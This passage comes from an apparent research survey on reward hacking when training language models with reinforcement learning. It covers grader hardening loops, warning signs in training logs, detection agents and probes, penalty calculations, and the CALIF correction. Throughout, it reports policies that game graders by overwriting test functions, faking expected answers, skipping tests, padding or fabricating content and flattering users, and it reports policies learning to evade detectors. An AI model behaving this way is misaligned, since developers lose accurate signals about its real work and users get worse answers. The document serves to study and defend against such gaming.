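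A detection rule is often the quickest fix. In the *Gaia2* team's training experiments, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its messages, which overwhelmed the model grader and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a general style check stopped the exploit. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu keeps generating negative criteria as new exploits appear during training. However, the policy may learn to evade a detection rule. A later section covers the measured effects.

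Some tasks need to change because no grader could score them properly. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Checking the final state inside the test container can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion. In small experiments, the company Prime Intellect found that hacking becomes the main way to raise the reward when the intended task is too hard, which agrees with the coding results from Wong and colleagues. Prime Intellect also found that describing the intended behaviour in more detail sometimes encouraged hacking, so clearer instructions are not a dependable fix.

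A large developer has to make these repairs in many environments at once. Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026. It flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

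### Attacking graders before training

OpenAI discovered the padding only after a training run. A developer can search for exploits earlier by instructing a model to cheat. *RubricArmor* does this for rubrics, and Zhong and colleagues do it for graders that run code. In their loop, a hacker model tries to earn full reward without doing the task, a fixer model patches the grader, and a solver model attempts the task honestly to check that it is still possible.

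Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, extended the method. They first moved the grader into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files it needed to assess. The hacker could read the grader's code, which helped a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might later exploit. Each patch had to pass three checks:

1. A reviewer model confirms that the patch hasn't weakened the grader or changed the task.
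2. Saved honest solutions still pass.
3. A model with no hints solves the task from scratch.

The hacker then attacked the patched grader, and the cycle repeated for up to 15 rounds. The table shows results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, hardened the graders, and the stronger Claude Opus 5 then attempted each task both honestly and as an attacker.

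| Version of the grader | Honest success | Attack success, code hidden | Attack success, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair based on up to 15 attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repeated, without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Repeated repair did better than a single repair because each patch led the hacker to a different weakness. In one programming task, the hacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer replaced it with a new function. The hacker overwrote that function, so the fixer moved the comparison into the tests. Later attacks faked the expected answers, skipped tests or ended the program early.

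The checks protected honest work but made the grader slightly less secure. In another task, a patched grader accepted all 11 saved solutions, and only a fresh honest attempt revealed that the patch blocked a file the new solution needed. The original loop used a single honest attempt to check each patch. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, it reduced the honest success rate from 76.1% to 65.2%, partly because some patches accepted only one way of solving a problem.

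Most attacks still succeeded against even the best version when the attacker could read the code. A policy in training usually can't read it, but it makes many thousands of attempts and receives a score for each, so it may find loopholes that a few deliberate attacks miss. We also can't use these results to predict when hacking would take over. *SimHack* (2026) found that a policy with a higher hacking rate before training doesn't necessarily reach a 50% hacking rate sooner. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the tasks could alter the timing considerably. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of their hardened graders on reinforcement learning to future work.

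A related proposal would have the policy itself report weak graders. During training, the policy could submit a report instead of a solution, and an accepted report would earn slightly more than passing the task, perhaps 110% of the full reward. As evidence, the report would include two nearly identical answers that should both fail, one of which passes because it contains the exploit. A panel of model graders would examine the report, and a person would confirm it before anyone repaired the environment. Developers would also include some environments they believed to be secure, to catch policies that report everything. The proposal is untested, and the panel would be another grader the policy could exploit.

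## Finding exploits in training traces

Developers can't find exploits by watching the average reward, because it rises whether the policy is learning the task or learning an exploit that the grader scores as good work. For example, the padded medical answers raised OpenAI's scores without improving accuracy.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

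score = true quality + effect of the judge's biases + noise

A reward score is the sum of the answer's quality and the grader's error. Hacking raises the error rather than the quality, but the training log records only the total, so finding an exploit requires either measuring quality separately or reading the answers closely.

### Warning signs and their honest causes

The most direct sign of an exploit is a growing gap between the training grader's scores and those of a held-out judge, a person or another grader whose scores never enter training. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports this comparison for agents that operate desktop software, with every training rollout scored by both the reward model and a rule-based check. When a reward model called CUAJudge supplied the reward, the pass rate according to CUAJudge rose by 30.1 points, but the pass rate according to the rule-based check rose by only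 5.1. With the paper's own reward model, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

A change in the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score is more informative than the gap's size. Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, point out that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down but can't make one judge's curve rise while the other's falls. In their medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run, so it was practical only for periodic checks.

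The gap between the results of an exploitable checker and a secure one can also widen when a model learns to solve problems honestly. In *Investigating reward hacking*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, each coding problem had both kinds of checker. Part of the gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the exploitable checker had too few tests to catch.

A held-out judge can also miss hacking if it shares the training judge's biases. Wang and colleagues trained one model with a judge biased toward self-praise and another without that bias. On an instruction-following benchmark, the first model's score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while the second's rose to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the first scored 10.5 and the second 8.5. Having people grade a small sample helps guard against shared biases.

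Another sign is one criterion's score rising alone. The reward for Verma's search agent included a score for grounding answers in the retrieved text, which reached about 88% while the share of exactly correct answers fell. But policies often learn easy criteria first, so an early jump in the formatting score is normal. If that score reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, the cause may also be a bug in the code that extracts the answer. A lone rise is more suspicious when scores on the harder criteria fall, or stay flat long after the easy one has levelled off.

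A sudden rise or fall in answer length can be a sign of hacking. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer from the largest model late in training hit the length limit. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a policy whose answers shrank to openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. Honest learning also changes length, since a policy that learns to check its work writes more and one that learns a better method may write less. Verma adds that some ways of averaging the training loss over tokens favour long correct answers over short ones, so length can also change for reasons unrelated to the grader.

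*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects reward hacking by cutting off a model's reasoning at successive points and measuring how early the reasoning is sufficient to earn the reward. A model that has found the answer in the problem's ID number, for instance, needs hardly any reasoning. The test improved detection by more than 65% on mathematics and 30% on coding, compared with language models that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. A model also needs less reasoning when a question is easy or its skill has improved, so needing little reasoning is stronger evidence of cheating on problems that are hard for models that don't cheat.

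Near-identical answers to different prompts suggest that the reward no longer depends on the question. In Yang and colleagues' runs without dropout, answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. But some tasks call for a fixed layout, and Verma describes runs in which limits on each update made the policy's outputs identical without any exploit. One can check by grading an answer against a different prompt. If it still scores well, the grader is rewarding the template.

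High scores on tasks that seemed unsolvable are also worth investigating, though the policy may have improved or the developer may have misjudged the task. EleutherAI proposes adding "canaries", or easily hackable problems, to the evaluation set. A developer could give a canary no honest solution, for example by including a test that contradicts the instructions, so that a high score is clearer evidence of an exploit. A canary can only reveal the kinds of exploit it makes possible.

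### What to log and which rollouts to read

Verma recommends keeping one record per rollout, containing the full text, the tool calls, the score on each criterion, and flags for answers that were cut off or that the grader couldn't read. The record should also include the grader's version, because scores before and after a repair aren't comparable. These logs are large, so Verma suggests keeping every evaluation rollout and, if necessary, only a sample of the training rollouts.

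The sample should include the rollouts with the highest advantages, since training reinforces those most. Choosing by raw score would mostly select answers to easy prompts, where full marks are common. An exploit on a hard prompt may be the only passing answer in its group, so it helps to compare it with the failed attempts at the same prompt.

Comparing the top-scoring answers with a random sample of answers to the same prompts can help show which features earn the reward. If 60% of the answers in both groups end with a summary, the summary probably isn't what earns the reward. Rollouts from earlier checkpoints then show whether a habit is new. A habit that was equally common before training is unlikely to have come from the reward.

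Rare exploits are easy to miss in a small sample of rollouts. If 5% of the top-scoring rollouts contain an exploit, someone who reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 40%, and it takes about 300 rollouts to reach 95%. These figures assume that the reader recognises the exploit on sight.

### CHERRL: hacking with a known starting point

It is hard to test a detection method on ordinary training runs, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL that solves this by planting a known bias in the judge. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and another checks for a particular feature:

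reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The policy receives only the total, while the researchers record both parts. They tested four biases: lexical (favouring certain words), tone (blessing phrases), self-praise and format (a rigid three-part structure). They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each bias on two sets of tasks, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs.

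They defined the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds, which gave a range of onsets, and used the most frequent one as the reference. The table also includes estimates from their detection agent, discussed below.

| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
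|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |

Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability (how soon the policy finds it) from its exploitability (how fast the behaviour then spreads). They relate discoverability to an odds ratio that measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps. If the feature appears in 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. The policy generally found features with higher ratios sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the successful answers they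 appeared in. However, there were only six runs, and the ratio doesn't account for how common the feature was at the start, which could also explain the timing.

A feature seems easier to exploit when the model can easily produce it. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model succeeded at least 95% of the time for the words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. The format exploit also spread most slowly, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

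### Locating the onset from logs

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model with tools for reading rollouts, computing statistics and tracking hypotheses. It can read the step, prompt, answer, total score and rubric, but not the separate bonus or the name of the bias. It usually begins by comparing early and late checkpoints and proposing a shortcut. It then measures how often the shortcut appears at steps in between, narrows the search to the steps where it becomes common, and reports when it began, with supporting evidence.

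Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with simple monitors that judged samples from 16 fixed steps separately. The table shows the total error, in training steps, over the six runs.

| Detector | Distance from reference onsets | Distance outside the ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
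| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

In the fairest comparison, between the two agents that used Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA's search procedure cut the total error from 198 steps to 120. Each RHDA run cost about five cents. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment doesn't measure how often RHDA would wrongly flag a run without hacking.

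A good estimate of when the exploit began didn't always come with a correct diagnosis. On the HealthBench self-praise run, the version with the larger model was only one step off but called the exploit a format template. On the HealthBench lexical run, the other version labelled the problem length inflation, although its evidence included the planted "feel free" closing. A developer who acted on that label might shorten the answers and leave the exploit in place, so someone still has to read the examples.

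Skipping intermediate checkpoints can make an exploit seem to start later than it did. In one trial during development, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It placed the onset at step 631, where the exploit was obvious, instead of step 116, where it first took hold. People auditing a run by hand can avoid this error by counting how often a suspected exploit appears at widely spaced checkpoints, then reading more closely around the point where the count rises.

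### Judging traces side by side

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether comparison helps detect reward hacking in individual traces. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations, 249 of them honest, and covers 54 categories of exploit, from rewriting tests to manipulating timeouts. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them.

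The researchers gave language models either one conversation at a time or a mixed group of five or ten. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. These are F1 scores averaged over the hacked and honest classes, so they don't measure the share of hacks it caught. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most with groups of ten, by 34 points. On single conversations, it raised no false alarms but missed many hacks.

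Models identified the type of exploit more reliably when honest traces made up a larger share of the group. Late in training, most traces in a GRPO group may contain the exploit, leaving few honest ones for comparison. Adding rollouts from an earlier checkpoint could supply more honest traces, though the study didn't test this.

The models were much better at recognising mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, than ones that depended on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. They often excused a hack because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had openly described what it did. They also tended to dismiss deliberately poor solutions as weak engineering. Wong and colleagues address part of this problem by prompting their own detector to judge a response by what it does and disregard any explanations it gives. If such a detector's output is used as reward,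 however, the policy can learn to evade the detector.

TRACE uses synthetic conversations with hacks meant to be subtle, so its detection rates may not carry over to real training logs. The models also date from January 2026 or earlier. The benefit of comparison is the more useful finding, and it fits RHDA's advantage over monitors that judged each step separately.

### Estimating exploit rates before they rise

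Reading traces can't reveal an exploit that hasn't yet appeared in the sample. EleutherAI tried to estimate how often such exploits occur with importance sampling, a method that makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on exploits without any reasoning. The donor then wrote reasoning that tended to lead to exploits. The researchers gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and let it finish.

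Each exploit that followed counted in proportion to

P(original model writes the opening) / P(donor writes the opening)

Suppose an opening leads to an exploit 4% of the time, but the original model is only a thousandth as likely as the donor to write that opening. The estimated exploit rate is then 0.04 × 0.001, or 4 in 100,000.

Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint the method gave a rate of 3 in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. Later estimates were closer but still noisy, and some exceeded 100%. A low estimate therefore can't establish that a run is safe.

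EleutherAI traced much of the error to how early exploits arise. The first exploits mostly arose by accident from ordinary reasoning, whereas the donor's openings steered the model towards deliberate ones. Of the 56 exploits EleutherAI examined from training step 15, 62.5% came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used it to predict which types of exploit would exceed 10% of answers. Over about the first 14 steps, the trend was steeper for every type that later passed that threshold than for any type that didn't. But the test had only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that stayed below the threshold came from models trained on unrelated material. The experiment also used fine-tuning on example exploits instead of reinforcement learning, so it's unclear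 whether the trend would give a warning in a real run.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made a related prediction for actual GRPO runs. They measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 empty answer patterns, such as a lone bracket, and how often the judge accepted it. The product, which they call exposure, gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

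exposure = answers per step × frequency of the pattern × acceptance rate

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1, which is the expected number of passing answers per step that contain it. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The first pattern should spread sooner, even though it passes the judge less often.

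Exploits spread in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to spread had the highest exposure. Acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted it in six runs, and frequency alone in two. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later became more common or dominant.

The researchers had to add the exploit patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data beforehand to get any exploits. The original model had produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and runs without the added examples showed no hacking within 300 steps. Measuring exposure is therefore most useful when the starting policy already produces exploits often enough for them to appear in a few thousand samples.

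### What inspection misses

Some exploits look like good work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, used held-out tests to catch programs written only to pass the visible ones. In three cases, the tests covered such a narrow range of inputs that an agent's rule of thumb passed both sets without solving the general problem. The researchers read only the programs that a language model or an automated test had flagged, so they could have missed other cases. A similar shortcut in a long medical or legal answer could be much harder to recognise, because the reader would have to know what a correct answer should contain.

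A search for known patterns can't count exploits that nobody has named. EleutherAI warns that even researchers with a precise estimate for one class of exploit could miss a more common one. RHDA's search is more open-ended, and in one run it identified the repeated use of "empower" without being given the word. But the planted biases left visible traces, such as a phrase or a layout, that statistics could detect. An exploit that takes a different form in every answer might leave no such pattern.

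Reviewers can rely less on a list of known exploits by grading a random sample of high-scoring answers themselves, without seeing the grader's scores, and then investigating the largest disagreements. This can expose an exploit that nobody has identified yet, but only if the reviewers can tell that the answer is bad.

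## Whether hardening reduces gaming

Developers can sometimes close a loophole completely, for instance by moving the grader to a place the policy can't access. When they can't, they usually add a rule that detects the exploit and penalizes it. No such rule catches every case, so the exploit may still increase the policy's expected reward.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an exploit earns R_e on average before penalties and honest work earns R_h. The rule flags a share d of exploits (the detection rate) and a share f of honest answers (the false-alarm rate), and each flagged rollout loses P. The averages become R_e − dP and R_h − fP, so the exploit stops paying when

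P(d − f) > R_e − R_h

If an exploit earns 2 points more than honest work, and the rule catches 90% of exploits but also flags 5% of honest answers, the penalty P must exceed 2 / 0.85, or about 2.4 points, for honest work to score higher on average. If the rule catches only half of exploits, P must exceed 2 / 0.45, or about 4.4. If the rule flags honest answers as often as exploits, no penalty is large enough.

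The detection rate can also fall during training. With a penalty of 3, the exploit in this example becomes worthwhile again once that rate drops below about 72%.

### Random and systematic detection errors

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues published a detailed test of detectors during training, using the coding task described earlier and two other tasks, on medical advice and biographies. They again trained the small Qwen3-4B model, with ten random seeds in each setting. For comparison, they also trained it with the loophole open and no detector, and with the loophole removed. The runs without the loophole indicate how well the model would do if the repair were perfect.

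The experiments used two kinds of real detector. One was a language model judge whose prompt described reward hacking in general terms but didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer). The coding probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery from unrelated datasets. The experiments also simulated detectors with purely random errors by reversing some of the true labels.

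On the coding task, an undetected exploit scores 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, a total of 3.5. When hacking broke out, the model was solving about 35% of problems honestly, for an average score of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, which is 1.95 less than the exploit. The researchers estimate that a detector with 90% accuracy and a penalty of 3 lowers the exploit's average to 0.8 and the honest average to about 1.25.

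The table applies the inequality to several detectors, using the same lead of 1.95. The probe's rates come from held-out coding answers.

| Detector | Exploits flagged | Honest answers flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 4.9 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 16.0 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
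| Probe, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 4.0 |

A penalty of 3 is enough only for the simulated detector with 90% accuracy. This is consistent with training, where most runs with the standard probe or the judge still ended in hacking. The final models solved slightly more problems than the untrained model when the judge was the detector, and slightly fewer when the probe was.

Penalty size doesn't explain everything, however. The simulated detector with 70% accuracy needs about the same penalty as the standard probe. Yet the simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving coding skill. This is probably because random errors follow no pattern that the policy could learn, whereas a policy trained against a real detector may learn to avoid it.

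A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Four judges were about equally accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. A model trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for one trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

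Checking the results with a different judge may not reveal the problem. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges that were not.

A probe trained on the exploit itself did much better. The researchers let three runs hack, trained a probe on the resulting answers, and repeated the runs with that probe as the detector. None of the repeated runs hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, although its readings became less reliable during training. As in the hardening cycle, the developer has to let the exploit appear before building a detector for it. Repeating whole runs would probably cost too much in large-scale training.

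The penalty needed also varies by prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the exploit earns an average of 3(1 − p) more reward than an honest attempt, before any penalty. With a penalty of 3 and a detector that is 90% accurate, P(d − f) is 2.4, so hacking still earns more reward on any prompt the model solves less than 20% of the time. This may partly explain why easier problems reduced hacking even in runs with a detector.

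### Penalties compared with screening

A larger penalty does more harm when the detector flags a correct solution by mistake. With a penalty of 3, that solution scores 0.5, the same as code that compiles but fails the tests. At the lenient threshold, the probe would flag about 40% of honest answers.

In the coding experiments, small or infrequent penalties did not prevent hacking at all. Hacking became less common as the detector accounted for more of the reward. But in the strongest setting, where the penalty rose with the detector's score and had twice the weight of the correctness reward, the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level in 40% of runs.

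Screening drops flagged rollouts from the update, so catching an exploit does not directly change how likely the policy is to repeat it. A missed exploit still receives full reward. If screening catches 90% of exploits, training reinforces a rare exploit about a tenth as often as it would without screening, but the exploit becomes less common only if reinforcing honest answers displaces it. A large enough penalty on flagged rollouts directly reduces the exploit's probability, but it also makes the detector's output part of the training objective.

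Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the detector is a probe, because probe readings stayed more reliable under screening than under penalties. Some screening runs with probes still ended in hacking. When the detector was a judge, screening had no advantage over penalties.

These results are less encouraging than the same researchers' preliminary findings from December 2025, which came from three runs per setting and 200 training steps. In those runs, probe-based penalties almost eliminated hacking and worked better than a simulated detector with 90% accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an interim version of the work, reported that the best methods performed as well as training without loopholes, with no significant increase in hacking.

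With ten seeds and 400 steps, the simulated detector did better than the probe, reversing the earlier order. Chance probably explains some of the change, because the model had hacked in just one of the three December runs with the simulated detector. The researchers had also doubled the length of training, which gave hacking more time to emerge.

### Better detectors for medical advice and biographies

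The medical task rewards sycophancy. The policy earns 1 point for an answer that matches a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that matches the patient's suggestion. In half of the training prompts, that suggestion is wrong. A policy that answers honestly and is right a quarter of the time averages about 0.25 points, so it would earn more by agreeing with the patient until it becomes more skilled.

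In the biography task, the policy earns reward for the number of factual claims, the share of them that Wikipedia supports, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counts double, a loophole that encourages the policy to invent facts. The researchers count a biography as hacked if it scores above 0.7 for detail and below 0.2 for correctness.

The detectors were improved by lowering their thresholds so that they flagged more answers, and by replacing some of the hardest prompts with easier ones. The judge was also replaced with a more capable one, and the probe was used for screening instead of penalties. On the medical task, the improved judge reduced sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points and the improved probe by 22.4, compared with runs that had no detector. Both brought it down to about the level of loophole-free training. The probe lowered medical performance by 1.2 points,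 and the judge had no measurable effect on it.

On biographies, the improved judge reduced the share of hacked answers by 86.2 percentage points, while the improved probe reduced it by 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacked biographies in a test before training, but it caught about 30% of those produced as hacking became dominant during training. The table gives average scores on test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

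| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Loophole removed | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole open, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Original judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Original probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge restored the balance between detail and accuracy, but correctness remained well below the 0.49 reached with loophole-free training. When the researchers undid the changes one at a time, they found that both the lower threshold and the more capable judge were essential. For the probe, by contrast, the easier prompts and screening made hacking slightly worse.

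Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance. The medical judge came closest, although its performance was compared with runs that had no detector, not with loophole-free training. The experiments used one small model and loopholes that the researchers understood well enough to label every hack. A developer who is unsure what the exploit looks like would have more trouble setting the thresholds.

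### Judges that reason before scoring

Another way to harden grading is to replace a weak model grader with a better one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps if the grader reasons in text before scoring. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge and trained smaller judges to predict its 0-to-9 scores. They then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

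Judges without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the policies eventually earned the maximum score from the judge used in training, while the reference judge's scores fell. With larger judges, the reference scores peaked higher and declined later, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

Policies trained against the best reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the reference judge. The table shows how closely several of the small judges agreed with the reference judge before policy training (100 is perfect agreement).

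| Small judge | Agreement | Policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples from the reference judge | 86.0 | Fell after an early peak |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell, more severely than with medium reasoning |
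| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test didn't predict these outcomes. The judge with rubrics agreed slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but policies still learned to game it.

The high scores in the last row were misleading too. When the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it consistently gamed the judges instead of doing what users asked. Its answers fooled both the training judge and the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times. They also fooled GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard, where the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

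The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges reduce gaming. Using them raised the score from a stronger judge, which many studies treat as evidence of real improvement, but here the outputs fooled that judge too.

Reasoning judges can also use as much computing power as the policy itself, because they write out their reasoning for every rollout.

### A correction for instruction following

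*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies a grader that accurately checks only part of each task. Each prompt combines a request with constraints that a program can verify, such as including exactly five numbers. The program doesn't check whether the answer addresses the request.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote a useful explanation in response to one request without constraints, and three language models rated its quality 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program accepted this answer, but the three models rated its quality only 2.00.

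Reinforcement learning can make models more likely to give answers that satisfy constraint checks but are otherwise poor. In all three pairs of checkpoints from the public OLMo 3 models, the version trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it. That training also covered other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint checks.

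The correction, called CALIF, starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

The program's verdict stands in for the first factor, which concerns whether the answer meets the constraints. The ordinary reward omits the second factor, which is how likely the answer would be as a response to the request alone. CALIF estimates this likelihood by averaging the log-probabilities that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the answer's tokens when the prompt contains only the request.

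Before training, the original model writes two reference answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. Their average log-probabilities set a lower and an upper limit. If v is the share of constraints that a new answer satisfies, the reward is usually as follows.

| Average log-probability of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | v |
| Between the limits | v + 0.1 if v is above zero, otherwise 0 |
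| Above the upper limit | 0 |

The lower limit discourages answers that satisfy the constraints but neglect the request. The upper limit is necessary because repetitive text is also highly predictable. The results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model show what happened without each limit.

| Reward used in training | Constraints satisfied | Quality, out of 10 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
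| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraint checks plus a direct reward for likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across five combinations of model and reasoning mode, ordinary training raised the share of satisfied constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised the share less, to 34.6%, but kept quality at 4.59. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while ordinary training did so in 14.

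The improvement is good evidence of less gaming, because the model that rated quality had no part in the reward. A stronger KL penalty could not achieve as much. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the small model's original quality, the small model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

Even the bonus of 0.1 determines which answers GRPO favors when all the answers in a group satisfy the same constraints, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

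CALIF achieved less than half of ordinary training's apparent gain in constraint satisfaction, but some of that gain came from lower-quality answers. On prompts where ordinary training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points, compared with 0.28 under CALIF. The method also depends on the original model already answering the request well. If it doesn't, CALIF's limits could hold back better answers that are unlikely under the original model, or reject good answers for being too predictable.

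Yoon and colleagues also replaced the likelihood bonus with one from a model grader that scored quality directly. This generally produced higher ratings for quality, as expected, because the training judge used the same prompt as the final evaluation. CALIF, which doesn't need a separate judge, still did better on 10 of 11 measures for one model and 7 of 11 for another.

### Evidence from production models

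Developers have published some evidence from training their own large models, but most of it describes problems and fixes without comparing runs that differ only in the fix.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about reward hacking strategies and then trained it on real Anthropic environments. They found that learning to hack these environments could lead to severe misalignment more generally. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025), lists three effective countermeasures: preventing hacking, making training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable.

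The study gives a good reason to prevent hacking, but it doesn't measure how much hardening would reduce hacking in an ordinary run, because the researchers had taught the model about exploits beforehand. Inoculation prompting is meant mainly to limit the wider effects of hacking. In the December 2025 coding experiments, its effect on hacking itself varied greatly between runs.

Rewards can also produce odd habits that don't look like cheating. Wong and colleagues list OpenAI's 2026 account of its models' tendency to bring up goblins among recent examples of reward hacking in frontier training, but they don't present it as a test of a fix.

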